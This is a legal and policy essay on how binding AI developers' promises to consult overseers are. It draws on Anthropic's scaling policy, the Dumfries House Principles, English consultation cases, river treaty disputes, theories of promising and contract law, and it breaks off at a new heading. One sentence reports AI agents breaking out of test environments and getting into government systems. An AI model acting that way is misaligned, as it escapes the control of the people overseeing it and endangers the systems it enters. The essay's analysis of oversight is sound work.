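# Enforceability of AI Developers' Commitments to Consult Oversight Bodies

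## Promises to consult an overseer: who makes them and in what form

Companies that build advanced AI models often promise to consult someone outside their management before they train, release or change something. This overseer may be a government testing institute, a state attorney general, an independent board or a hired evaluator, and it may or may not have power over the developer. Some of these promises appear in press releases and others in contracts, and how binding the same wording is can vary greatly depending on where it appears.

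In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to consult an overseer in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its models. The new version required the company's board of directors to approve any change to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and who choose some of its directors. If the board had changed the policy and told the trustees only afterward, it would have broken the promise, but it is much less clear that there would have been any consequences. The policy was Anthropic's own document, the trustees had paid nothing for the promise, and the text set no penalty. The trustees could have complained and, in time, chosen different directors, but their power to choose directors comes from the company's charter and did not depend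 on the policy.

### Notifying, consulting, approving

Promises to involve an overseer differ first in how much they ask of the developer. Three points on the scale matter most.

- **Notify**: the developer tells the overseer something and need not wait for a reply. Example: a developer emails a government institute on the day it releases a model.
- **Consult**: the developer seeks the overseer's view while the decision is still open, and considers it before deciding. Example: a developer hands over the model a month before the planned release and weighs the institute's findings before it fixes the date.
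- **Approval right**: the overseer can stop the action by withholding consent. Example: a model stays unreleased until a safety committee votes to let it out.

A developer that has already made up its mind is only giving notice, however early it tells the overseer. A developer that promises to consult still keeps the decision, so it can hear a strong objection and go ahead without breaking its promise. A right of approval gives the overseer part of the decision. If the developer needs consent, an overseer with too few staff to study a model blocks the release by doing nothing, whereas if the overseer only has a right to object within thirty days, doing nothing allows the release.

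Developers often use none of these three words in their actual promises. They promise instead to "work with" governments, "engage" experts or "seek input", phrases that could fall almost anywhere on the scale.

### Who the overseers are

Government testing bodies have the closest access to the models. The two best known are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI, known by the acronym CAISI until autumn 2026). Both test models by agreement with developers, sometimes before release, and both can draw on government knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks that companies lack. They can report what they find, but that does not give them the power to stop a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Lack of statutory powers for model access" and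 "Power to stop" as separate gaps. The separation is sensible, because an institute could gain a legal right to examine models and still be unable to stop a release. The committee also lists controls on training and internal deployment separately from pre-release evidence. A promise to consult before release does not cover what a developer does with a model in-house before then.

By contrast, the attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, can demand documents and sworn answers and take a company to court. In many states the office also supervises charities, which gives it leverage over any developer with a nonprofit parent. But it has no laboratory for testing models, and it must also handle the rest of the state's legal work.

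An independent board is part of the corporate structure but separate from management. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is a committee of its nonprofit's board. Such a body can in principle see anything the company has, but in practice it sees only what management brings to it unless it has its own staff. The company's governing documents set its powers, which can range from giving advice to delaying a release.

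Contracted evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous capabilities and for behaviour that escapes human control. They may understand a model better than any other outsider, but the developer decides what they can see and for how long. If they are dissatisfied with the developer's response, they can publish their findings (where the contract permits) or decline to work with the company again.

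Overseers with technical knowledge tend to lack legal power, and those with legal power tend to lack technical knowledge. An attorney general could compel a developer to act but may not know what to ask for, while an evaluator usually knows but can't compel the developer.

### Five forms of promise

Promises also differ in the kind of document that contains them. A promise is more binding when it is clear which developer made it, when it was made to a specific party, and when the developer cannot change it alone. The ranking below is approximate, because a statute can make a normally weaker kind of document more binding than a stronger one, and careless drafting can make a contract less binding.

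**Public principles.** The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are a recent example of the loosest form of promise. King Charles III gathered AI executives in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy talks, then ran the confidential discussions that produced the text. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) reports that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, and gives the aim as "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame values and limits for judging later choices.

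Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headline principles, and none creates a duty to consult an overseer. The closest are "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable" and "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate", but neither names a body to which developers must account. Each principle also has "practical implications", and those reported in the press come little closer. One would let people appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions about health, justice, education or security, which protects the people affected but puts no outside check on the developer. Another, the only reported passage about consulting outsiders, warns that data centres built without community engagement may prove unsustainable. It concerns local communities and is worded as a prediction, not a commitment.

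Other passages are sterner but do not concern consultation. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the line "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which is about who answers for harm rather than whom to ask beforehand. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) relays from the Guardian that red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement, which is a job for governments. A duty to consult needs at least a developer who must ask, a body to be asked and a decision to ask about, and no passage in this coverage supplies all three.

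Sources disagree on whether the companies signed the Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them signatories and cites the BBC. But according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), the BBC reported only that the companies agreed to the text, and none formally signed it. Royal sources told the PA news agency that the firms showed voluntary support by helping with drafting and attending the launch. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, also finds no list of signatories. Neither Freedom Bunker nor Faisal is a strong source, but the Ditchley Foundation's own announcement fits their account better, since it refers to "participants" who "contributed to the development" of the text. Anyone who wanted to hold Nvidia to the Principles would first have to argue that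 sending people to a reception amounts to a promise. The Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes the King as saying at the launch that the thinking behind the Principles "places obligations on all of us", but such a general obligation would be hard to enforce against a particular company.

Thesis9 notes that no body checks compliance and sees the value as indirect, because campaigners, journalists and regulators can quote the text when a company behaves otherwise. That seems right for the specific passages, since a company that removed every route to a human appeal would plainly have departed from the text. It is hard to imagine what would count as a departure from a statement as vague as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense".

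A signed political accord makes clear who made the promise. The heads of several large technology companies signed one at the White House in September 2026. Earlier commitments were looser. In July 2023, seven US companies gave the White House voluntary commitments that included testing by independent experts before release. In May 2024, around the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks, so a company could have honoured that commitment by explaining that no outsider took part.

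Developers now make the promise to a government, but governments change. The administration that received the 2023 commitments left office eighteen months later.

A **published safety framework** is a developer's own policy on how it assesses and handles severe risks from its models, and it is usually far more exact than an accord. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, the company *would* seek input from outside experts while it assessed a model's capabilities and safeguards, and *might* also seek their input before the final decision. It *would* notify a US government body if a model needed protections above a certain standard. Only the provisions with "would" are promises, and the second of these is only a promise to notify. The weakness of these frameworks is that the developer writes the text and can rewrite it. Anthropic published three versions between September 2023 and March 2025.

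Some developers sign an agreement with the overseer, which then has its own copy and can compare the developer's conduct with it. Examples include OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general and the agreements under which government institutes test models. If the agreement is properly drafted, the developer can no longer change the terms alone. It may still lack legal force, because governments often use memoranda of understanding, which record what each side intends and may state that neither is legally bound.

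A developer can make its promise a term in its corporate charter or in a contract. A charter limits what the company's directors may validly do, and amending it takes a formal procedure, often with a shareholder vote. A contract lets the other party sue over a breach. Microsoft and OpenAI announced such a contract term in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. This is close to an approval right, and a strict one, because Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue depended on the panel's decision. But the term was meant to protect Microsoft, and a member of the public who thought the panel had been too lenient would have had no obvious way to rely on it.

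The legal form of a promise and how much it commits the developer to do vary independently. A developer can sign an enforceable contract that only requires it to email an overseer, or it can endorse, in a non-binding statement of principles, the idea that some capabilities are too dangerous to build without international agreement. Readers therefore learn little from the fact that a commitment is "binding" unless they also know what the developer committed to do.

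### Why developers promise at all

Companies and their hosts most often give trust as the motive for these promises. The Ditchley Foundation writes that the Principles aim to build trust in AI, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that AI will not spread through the British economy without it. The committee adds that recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems, have damaged that trust. A promise made to build trust has much of its effect on the day it is announced, well before anyone can see whether the developer keeps it.

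Developers may also hope to head off regulation. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027. Companies that already consult outsiders can argue that requiring it would add little. This motive is hard to prove, and it cannot be the only one, since The National notes that the largest developers have themselves called for more oversight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the Principles but told the BBC, according to Thesis9, that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. Voluntary consultation lets them do so, because they still choose whether to consult.

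Developers sometimes bargain with an overseer because they need something only it can give. For example, OpenAI wanted to restructure, and California's attorney general was in a position to object. Promises made in such a bargain are likely to be more specific than those made for publicity, because the overseer has a say in the wording and a reason to care about it.

Developers also consult in order to learn. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said at the launch that the Principles raise questions "that cannot be left to technologists alone". The same is true of narrower questions. For example, a company that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent may find the best judges in government. Developers need no enforcement while this motive lasts, but it is presumably weakest when they expect the answer to be "wait" and a competitor is about to release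 a model.

### Duty, enforcement and effect

Any promise to consult raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether it creates a duty, whether anyone can enforce that duty, and whether the promise changes what the developer decides. Enforcing the duty means obtaining an order, a penalty or compensation when the developer breaks it.

Three questions about a promise to consult can have different answers: whether it imposes a duty, whether anyone can enforce it in court, and whether the consultation affects what the developer does. Anthropic's promise to consult its trustees was worded like a duty, and it is doubtful that anyone could have enforced it in court, but the board had some reason to listen to people who choose directors. A developer might sign an enforceable contract to consult an evaluator, fulfill every term, and still release the same model it had always planned to release.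 A government institute might find a flaw in a model that the developer had no obligation to show it, and the developer might fix the flaw the same week. Evidence that nobody can sue over a promise therefore answers only the second question, and evidence that a developer repaired a model on an overseer's advice answers only the third. The first depends mostly on the promise's wording, especially on what the developer must do before it can claim to have consulted anyone.

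## What counts as having consulted

Suppose a developer promises to "consult the UK AISI before releasing a major new model". On a Thursday it emails the institute a two-page description, gets no reply, and releases the model the following Monday. The promise doesn't define "major", "consult" or "before", so it is hard to say whether the developer kept it, and nobody can enforce a commitment without being able to tell whether the developer has broken it.

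A promise to consult has six parts:

- The trigger: which event sets off the duty (a new model, a large training run, a change to the safety framework), and who judges whether it has happened.
- The timing: how early in the decision the developer must ask.
- The information: whether the overseer gets a summary, the test results or the model itself.
- The time to reply: how long the overseer has, and what follows if it stays silent.
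- The consideration: what the developer must do with the overseer's view.
- The answer: whether the developer must tell the overseer what it decided and why.

The promise in the example settles none of them properly. Even a promise that settles all six fails if its verb is weak, as when OpenAI changed "will" to "may" in its safety framework.

### Four tests from English law

English courts have spent forty years on the middle of this list, because English public bodies often have to consult people before they close a school or cut a benefit. The tests come from *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Sheldon, in *Consultation and Legitimate Expectations*, traces them to a barrister in the case, Stephen Sedley, whose four propositions the judge adopted. Lawyers now call them the Gunning criteria:

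1. The body consults while its proposal is still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for the proposal to let people consider it intelligently and respond.
3. It gives them adequate time to do so.
4. It takes their responses conscientiously into account when it decides.

Under the first test, a body may have a preferred plan as long as it could still drop that plan. A body can also consult too early, when there is nothing definite to comment on. For an AI model, the right time to consult is probably after the model is finished enough to test and before the developer commits to a release.

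*Moseley* (2014) shows what the second test can require. Haringey council had to consult residents on a new council tax relief scheme. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), the council told them only about its preferred option, cutting relief by 18% to 22%. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was unlawful. Residents needed at least an outline of the realistic alternatives, such as raising the tax or spending reserves, and some indication of why the council had rejected them. By that standard, a developer that asks an institute whether its safeguards are adequate should also mention that it could delay the release or switch off the riskiest capability.

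The third and fourth tests are looser. Adequate time varies with the case, and "conscientiously" describes a state of mind, which an outsider can only infer from the record, for example from whether the decision-makers saw the responses and discussed them. None of the four tests covers what triggers the duty to consult, which a statute usually sets in English cases, and none requires the decision-makers to reply to the responses.

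Two later rulings extended the criteria. In *Coughlan*, a health authority wanted to close the home of a severely disabled woman after promising that she could live there for life. The Court of Appeal has since called the case the leading authority on fair consultation and quoted its central point that a body that chooses to consult must do it properly, even if no law obliged it to consult. Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* records the court's finding that the authority had run "certain risks" but had not significantly failed the criteria. In *Moseley*, the UK Supreme Court endorsed the criteria and held that the same standard of fairness applies whether the duty to consult comes from a statute or from judge-made law.

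Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) summarises the reasons *Moseley* also gave for consulting: consultation should improve the decision by bringing in relevant information and testing it, spare people a sense of injustice, and respect democratic principle. The first reason matters most when the overseer is a testing institute, because the institute is there for its expertise and its staff are not the people the decision will hurt. A developer should therefore give a technical overseer much more information than a council gives its residents.

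### A government held to its promise

The English case closest to an AI developer's public promise is about nuclear power. In a 2003 white paper the British government, which did not then support new nuclear power stations, promised "the fullest public consultation" before changing that policy. In July 2006, after a consultation, it announced its support for them. Greenpeace challenged the decision in court, arguing that the government had not presented clear proposals or enough information on cost and radioactive waste. In February 2007 Mr Justice Sullivan agreed that the process had been "seriously flawed" and unfair.

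Greenpeace had no contract with the government and relied instead on the doctrine of legitimate expectation, under which a court can hold a public body to a clear promise about how it will reach a decision. The test was still strict. The case note *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* quotes the judge as saying that something must have gone "clearly and radically wrong". Accounts of the remedy differ. Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007) describes a declaration, while The Independent reported an order quashing the decision. The minister conceded that he would have to consult again, and the government did so, but it still backed new nuclear stations in January 2008.

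This doctrine does not apply to AI developers' promises, though it would suit them well. Legitimate expectation is part of judicial review, the procedure by which courts supervise the use of public power. A government department holds its powers for the public's benefit, so courts can insist that it use them fairly, whereas a company may generally change its mind about its own business unless a contract or a statute stops it. English courts do sometimes review a private body that performs a public function, as they did with the City of London's takeover panel in the 1980s, but it would be a stretch to call the release of a commercial AI model a public function. If Google DeepMind had made the 2003 promise word for word, a claim like Greenpeace's would very likely have failed at the outset. The doctrine does apply to the UK AISI, which is part of government, so a developer might be able to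 hold the institute to a promise about procedure even though the institute could not do the same to the developer.

The Gunning criteria can still serve as a definition. A developer and an overseer could write them into an agreement, and a judge deciding what "consult" meant in a contract might well look to them for guidance, though they would not be binding.

### Consulting without needing consent

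Often neither a developer nor its overseer can give the other orders, whereas a council has authority over its residents. Neighbouring states are in a similar position, and international law has dealt with consultation between them, mostly about rivers.

A court is unlikely to read a commitment to consult an oversight body as giving that body a right of approval. In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), an arbitral tribunal refused to infer a similar right. France planned to dam the lake and divert its water into a French river to generate electricity. The water would otherwise have reached Spain by the river Carol, so France proposed to return an equal amount to the Carol before the border. An 1866 agreement required prior notice of such works and some protection for the interests on both sides, but Spain argued that France also needed its consent. The tribunal disagreed. It reasoned that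 requiring prior agreement would give Spain a veto over what France did on its own territory, and it would accept so heavy a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence. It also reasoned that if the two states had wanted to require consent, they would hardly have mentioned only notice.

France still had duties, and it could not escape them by deciding for itself that its works would harm nobody. This is relevant to what triggers consultation, because a developer that alone judges whether a model is "major" can avoid consulting by judging that it is not. France also could not simply take note of Spain's complaints. It had to try to satisfy Spain's interests as far as its own allowed, and to show that it was genuinely trying. It could then choose its own scheme. The tribunal also listed conduct that could bring sanctions, including abnormal delay, breaking off talks without justification,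 and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

The arbitrators judged whether France had met this standard by looking at how its offer had changed. France first offered compensation but no water, then the return of part of the water, and in 1954 the return of all of it. In 1955 it added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres, and in 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation. Spain's delegation turned down the last offer because it rejected any diversion. The tribunal found that France had complied.

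This method is useful because an outsider can see whether a plan has changed but not whether a board listened. However, a developer could pad its first plan with features it expects to give up, and an honest developer might change nothing because the overseer's objection was wrong.

### A clear breach with little consequence

A 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay on the River Uruguay, which they share, specified most of the six parts with unusual care. A state planning works that might affect the river first had to inform a joint commission, which had 30 days to decide whether the works might cause significant damage to the other state. If the commission thought they might, or reached no decision, the planning state had to send its neighbour the technical data. The neighbour then had 180 days to respond. If it did not respond, the work could go ahead. If it objected, it had to give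 technical reasons and suggest changes, and the two states then had another 180 days to negotiate.

Uruguay authorised two pulp mills without following these steps. The commission asked for information several times, but received only a public summary of the environmental assessment for one mill and no document on the other. Uruguay authorised the first mill on 9 October 2003 and began to notify Argentina on 27 October. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. Uruguay pointed out that the mill companies had told the commission about their plans, but the court held that the duty to inform was Uruguay's own. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with a duty to inform its overseer probably could not meet it by showing that the overseer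 had read about the model in the press.

Argentina asked the court to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill that was already operating. The court refused, holding that its declaration of the breach was a sufficient remedy. The treaty had barred building only while the talks continued, so once they failed in February 2006, Uruguay could build at its own risk. Argentina also failed to prove that the mill was polluting the river in breach of the treaty, so it received no compensation either.

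In *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, Maljean-Dubois and Richard object that the court drew an artificial line between procedure and substance, which left a declaration as the only possible remedy. Their objection seems even stronger for AI, because one purpose of consulting is to find out whether a model is dangerous, and a developer that doesn't consult may destroy the best chance of proving harm later. But the court's position is hard to rebut. Argentina never had a right to stop the mill, so an order to pull it down would have left Argentina better off than if Uruguay had consulted properly.

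English courts can be just as cautious. In *Moseley* the Supreme Court declared Haringey's consultation unlawful but did not order a new one because it thought that would be disproportionate. A precise duty makes a breach easy to see, but the party in breach faces no serious consequence unless the promise or a statute provides for one.

### Hard cases

None of these rulings concerned an AI developer, so they can only suggest how someone might fairly read a promise to "consult".

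**The developer asks after it has fixed the launch date.** Uruguay gave notice too late because it had already authorised the mill. A launch date alone, however, does not prove that a developer has made up its mind. Better evidence would be whether anyone could still postpone the launch and whether the company had already promised the model to customers. If the date is fixed but the safeguards can still change, the developer has consulted on the safeguards and only given notice of the release. A partial launch during the consultation is harder to defend. Uruguay argued that laying foundations was only preparatory work, but the court treated it as part of building the mill. Early access for selected customers similarly looks like part of the launch.

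**The developer shares a summary but not the model.** Whether a summary is enough depends on what the developer is asking. The court in *Pulp Mills* accepted that the commission did not need a full assessment at the first stage, when it only had to decide whether the project deserved a closer look. The second stage called for much fuller data. A good summary could help an institute decide whether to test a model, but it could not support a view on whether the model helps people build weapons. With only a summary, the institute can comment on the developer's tests but can't run its own. An attorney general's office, however, might learn more from a frank summary than from a model it cannot test.

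**The overseer lacks the time to reply.** A developer that allows four days for work that takes four weeks fails the third Gunning test. If it allowed a reasonable period but the overseer was short of staff, it has probably kept its promise, since even the river treaty let work proceed after 180 days of silence. In the Lanoux case, too, France's pledge to leave the lake alone lapsed once the joint commission of engineers stopped doing useful work. But a reasonable period depends partly on what the developer knows. A company that sends three models in one week to a team it knows can test only one has not given adequate time for all three. At the first stage, the treaty sensibly sent a project on to fuller scrutiny, instead of clearing it, if the commission did not reply.

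**The developer hears an objection and proceeds without giving reasons.** A bare promise to consult allows this, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer weighed the objection and rejected it or never read it. The Lanoux tribunal expected France to *show* its concern for Spanish interests, so a long run of unexplained refusals could be evidence of bad faith, though a single one probably would not be. The answer matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because without it the duty to consider is almost impossible to check.

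**The developer releases in an emergency.** An English health authority tried to justify not consulting on similar grounds in the 1990s. According to Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Pow*, the authority recognised in February that it might have to close two hospitals temporarily, and by April it regarded this as the best option. In June it decided to close them without consulting anyone, citing urgency. The judge quashed the decision. As Legal Action Group reports the ruling, urgency is to be judged from when an identifiable proposal first emerges, and the authority's own delay had used up the time for consultation by June.

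On that reasoning, a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in the morning may ship a corrected model the same night. But a developer that has planned a release for months can't cite a competitor's announcement of a similar model as grounds for urgency. The two sides could agree in advance on a faster procedure for real emergencies, but the developer would have to follow it. Argentina and Uruguay agreed on a substitute procedure for one of the mills in 2004, but Uruguay never sent the promised information, so the court held it to its original duties. Even after a justified emergency release, the developer still has to decide whether to leave the model available, and it can consult the overseer about that.

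## Moral duty and contract: to whom the promise is owed

President Trump called the White House accord of September 2026 "morally binding". According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Taken literally, the phrase means that the six companies would wrong somebody by breaking their word, even if no court could do anything about it. That claim is hard to assess without knowing whom they would wrong. People owe everyone the duty not to harm them, but they owe a promise only to those they made it to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out. Similarly, only the parties to a contract can generally sue over it.

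### Two accounts of why promises bind

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains the duty to keep a promise by the assurance the promise gives its recipient. Suppose a developer deliberately leads a testing institute to expect every new model a month before release. The developer knows that the institute wants this assurance, speaks in order to provide it, and has good reason to think it has done so. Each side also knows what the other knows and intends. Under Scanlon's principle of fidelity, the developer must then hand over the models as promised unless the institute agrees otherwise or a special justification excuses it.

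The duty to keep a promise is stricter than the duty to be honest about one's plans. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that under Scanlon's weaker principles, someone who raises expectations without promising anything can simply warn the other person. Someone who has promised must keep the promise. The notes also describe Scanlon's example of a man who asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have acted the same without the promise, but he still has a complaint if the story gets out, because the promise gave him assurance. Similarly, an institute could fairly complain about a broken promise even if it had not hired anyone or changed any plan because of it.

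Critics have called Scanlon's account circular. The institute feels assured largely because it thinks the developer has a duty to perform, yet for Scanlon the duty arises only once the institute is assured. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but objects that his account wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. A developer with a long record of broken commitments might be an example. If nobody believes its promises, they assure nobody, and it would seem to have no duty to keep them. This would be odd, because a company could then free itself from its promises by becoming known for breaking them.

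The philosopher David Owens avoids this problem by treating a promise as a transfer of authority. If a friend promises Ann a lift home, Ann gains the right to require the lift, whether or not she expects the friend to turn up. Owens thinks people often want this kind of authority for its own sake, and that promising exists because it serves that interest. On his account, an untrustworthy developer's promise binds it as firmly as anyone else's. The authority can also be narrow. A promise to consult gives the institute the right to require the developer to ask, but no right to control what the developer then decides.

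Both accounts fit friends better than they fit companies and government bodies. Joseph Raz, who also defends the idea that promising is a power to create duties, says the value of this power needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold it. That seems right here. Ann might want a say over her evening for its own sake, but a testing institute presumably wants authority over a developer because other people need somebody to have it. That makes it less obvious that the developer owes the promise to the institute.

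### Overseer, public or state

A developer that promises to consult the UK AISI could owe that promise to the institute, to the British state or to the public. On Scanlon's account, the answer depends on whom the developer meant to reassure. For a published safety framework, that is mostly the public, along with customers and staff. On Owens's account, it depends on whom the developer put in a position to make demands of it. An institute with a signed agreement is easily seen to hold that position, but it is much harder to see how millions of readers of a company's website could exercise authority over the developer.

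To whom the developer made its promise affects who can release it. Suppose an overworked institute agrees to skip one model. If the developer made its promise to the institute, the institute's consent releases it. But if the developer told the public that outsiders would examine every model, the promise was not the institute's to waive. The same problem arises with the White House accord. If a later president told the companies they need not keep their commitments, this would release them only if they had made their promise to the US government, or to the president personally.

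To whom the promise is owed also matters if a government abolishes the institute that the developer promised to consult. Any authority that belonged to the institute alone presumably ends with it. If the developer made its promise to the state, the state can name a successor. A promise to the public is harder to judge. People probably cared less about the particular institute than about having someone competent outside the company examine the model, and the developer could still ask another evaluator to do that. On Scanlon's account, some duty therefore seems to remain, though the account leaves open how close the substitute must be. A developer that had lobbied for the closure would have a weak claim that its duty had lapsed.

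Less of the duty survives when a developer openly revises its policy. If a safety framework stated from the start that the developer might change it, a careful reader expected only that the developer would follow each version until it published the next. The developer can then drop its commitment to consult without breaking a promise, provided it announces the change before acting on it. Owens's account supports nearly the same conclusion, since a promise that the developer can cancel whenever it likes gives the other side hardly any authority. But if the chief executive has repeatedly said in public that the company will always consult, a revision clause on page 20 does not undo that assurance. A change made the day before a release, when the institute is already waiting for the model, also disappoints a much more definite expectation than a change made between models.

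A developer may plead instead that its competitors are not consulting anyone. Thomas Hobbes thought that where no power can compel both sides to keep an agreement, a reasonable suspicion can cancel it, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. But he added that the suspicion must rest on something that arose after the agreement, such as "some new fact". The companies that signed the accord knew at the time that they were rivals and that nobody had announced any enforcement, so they could cite a competitor's later breach, but not the general danger of being undercut.

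### What turns a promise into a contract

Unlike a moral duty, a contract lets someone go to court if the promise is broken. To find a contract, American and English judges usually look for an offer that the other side accepted, something of value given in return, terms definite enough to apply, and an intention to be legally bound. Each of these is hard to establish for a published safety framework.

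The closest precedents on offer and acceptance concern airlines' privacy policies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American space agency NASA asked Northwest Airlines for passenger data to use in security research. Northwest handed over the names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries of passengers who flew with it between July and December 2001. The airline had stated on its website that it gave third parties only the information needed to complete a customer's travel arrangements. Passengers sued, and in June 2004 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed the case, *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation*.

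LWN's *The value of privacy policies* quotes the judge's reasoning on the contract claim. The policy's wording left Northwest to decide which information was "relevant" and which third parties might need it. The passengers also had not claimed to have read the policy, so they could not show that they had accepted an offer. Samson, in *Edwin Dyer, et al. v. Northwest Airlines Corp., et al*, adds that the judge applied the usual rule that "general statements of policy are not contractual".

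A federal court in North Dakota reached the same result that September. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations*, Chief Judge Hovland (2004) held that broad statements of company policy do not generally give rise to contract claims, that the passengers had not alleged reading or relying on the policy, and that they had shown no damages. The ruling deserves slightly less weight than its confident tone suggests, because the passengers had not answered the airline's contract arguments and had already tried to drop the claim. In a similar case against JetBlue, however, the judge assumed that the airline's privacy policy was a valid contract even though no passenger claimed to have read it, as *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?* on Eric Goldman's blog notes with some surprise.

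An AI institute would have a stronger claim than the passengers in that it will certainly have read the framework, but a weaker one in that the passengers had bought tickets. If the framework lets the developer judge whether a new model is "major", the developer has the same sort of discretion that Northwest had over what was "relevant".

Lawyers call the thing given in return for a promise **consideration**. It need not be worth much, and courts rarely ask whether the exchange was fair. An institute could offer staff time, access to classified knowledge or a promise to keep the developer's secrets. California's attorney general had more to offer OpenAI in 2025, because the state could drop its objections to the company's restructuring. The trustees whom Anthropic promised to consult had given nothing in return. Under English law, a promise needs no consideration if it is made in a deed,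 which is a document signed with certain formalities. A developer that wanted to bind itself to the UK AISI could therefore do so by signing a deed in front of a witness.

A developer can also rule out a contract by denying any **intention to be bound**. A federal court in California held that Delta Air Lines owed its customers no contractual duty under its privacy policy, because the policy expressly disclaimed one. FBT Gibbons' *Do We Have a Contract?*, a law firm's commentary, describes this as the first case decided on the basis of such a disclaimer. If other courts follow it, a one-sentence disclaimer in a safety framework would be enough to defeat a contract claim.

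### Promises to negotiate and promises to consult

The remaining condition is that the terms be **definite**. Promises to negotiate are the best comparison because negotiation, like consultation, leaves the final decision open. Either side may still refuse a deal. English and American courts have treated these promises quite differently from each other.

In March 1987 Mr and Mrs Miles agreed in principle to sell their photographic processing business and its premises to the Walford brothers for £2 million. Mr Miles also promised to stop dealing with anyone else if, by that Friday, the brothers produced a letter from their bank confirming that it would finance the purchase. The bank wrote the letter, but within two weeks the Mileses had decided to sell to a company associated with their auditors. That company had raised an earlier offer by £100,000 to match the Walfords' price. The Walfords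 said the business was worth about £3 million and sued for the difference.

The Walfords lost in *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Mr Miles had not said how long he would keep other buyers away. The Walfords therefore argued for an implied duty to go on negotiating in good faith, under which Mr and Mrs Miles could withdraw only for a "proper reason". Lord Ackner, with whom the other four judges agreed, thought this unworkable. Mrs Miles had told the trial judge that she and her husband feared that they and their staff would not get on with one of the Walford brothers. Lord Ackner could not see how a court could decide whether such a reason was proper, or how a seller could know when he was free to withdraw. He concluded that "a bare agreement to negotiate has no legal content". He would, however, have enforced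 a promise not to deal with anyone else for a fixed period, if the buyer had given something for it.

The Delaware Supreme Court took a different view in *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013). SIGA owned an antiviral drug that it could not afford to develop, and it worked out the terms of a licence with PharmAthene. Nobody signed the term sheet, and each page had the footer "Non Binding Terms". But the two companies later signed a merger agreement that committed them to negotiate a licence in good faith if the merger failed (Jones Day, *Delaware Update*, 2013). The merger failed, and SIGA then insisted on terms far more favourable to itself than those on the sheet.

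The court held that the promise to negotiate in line with the term sheet was enforceable. Delaware Litigation's *Supreme Court Affirms Liability of SIGA Technologies to PharmAthene* (2013) explains that such a promise does not guarantee a final contract, because the parties may still differ in good faith, but it does bar a party from "renouncing the deal, abandoning the negotiations, or insisting on conditions" that conflict with the preliminary agreement. SIGA was bound despite the term sheet's non-binding footer because a binding contract referred back to the sheet. A testing agreement could similarly require a developer to follow the consultation steps in its own safety framework, giving legal force to a document that has none by itself.

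The two decisions conflict in principle, since the Walfords had relied on American authority and Lord Ackner rejected it. The facts may explain part of the difference. The Delaware judges could compare SIGA's later demands with a written term sheet, whereas the English judges would have had to determine what the Mileses were thinking.

A promise to consult should be easier to enforce than a promise to negotiate, because it has a natural end. The developer hands over the model, waits, considers the reply and decides. Even an English court could check from the dates whether the developer handed over the model and waited. The duty to consider the reply is more vulnerable to Lord Ackner's objection, because a judge would again have to decide whether the developer acted with an honest and open mind. For an agreement under English law, the safest wording is probably a fixed ban, such as a promise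 not to release a model until 30 days after the institute receives it. This closely resembles the fixed-period promise that Lord Ackner was willing to enforce. In Delaware, a promise to consult in good faith has a better chance of being enforced, particularly if the agreement sets out what the developer must send and when.

### Relying on a promise without a contract

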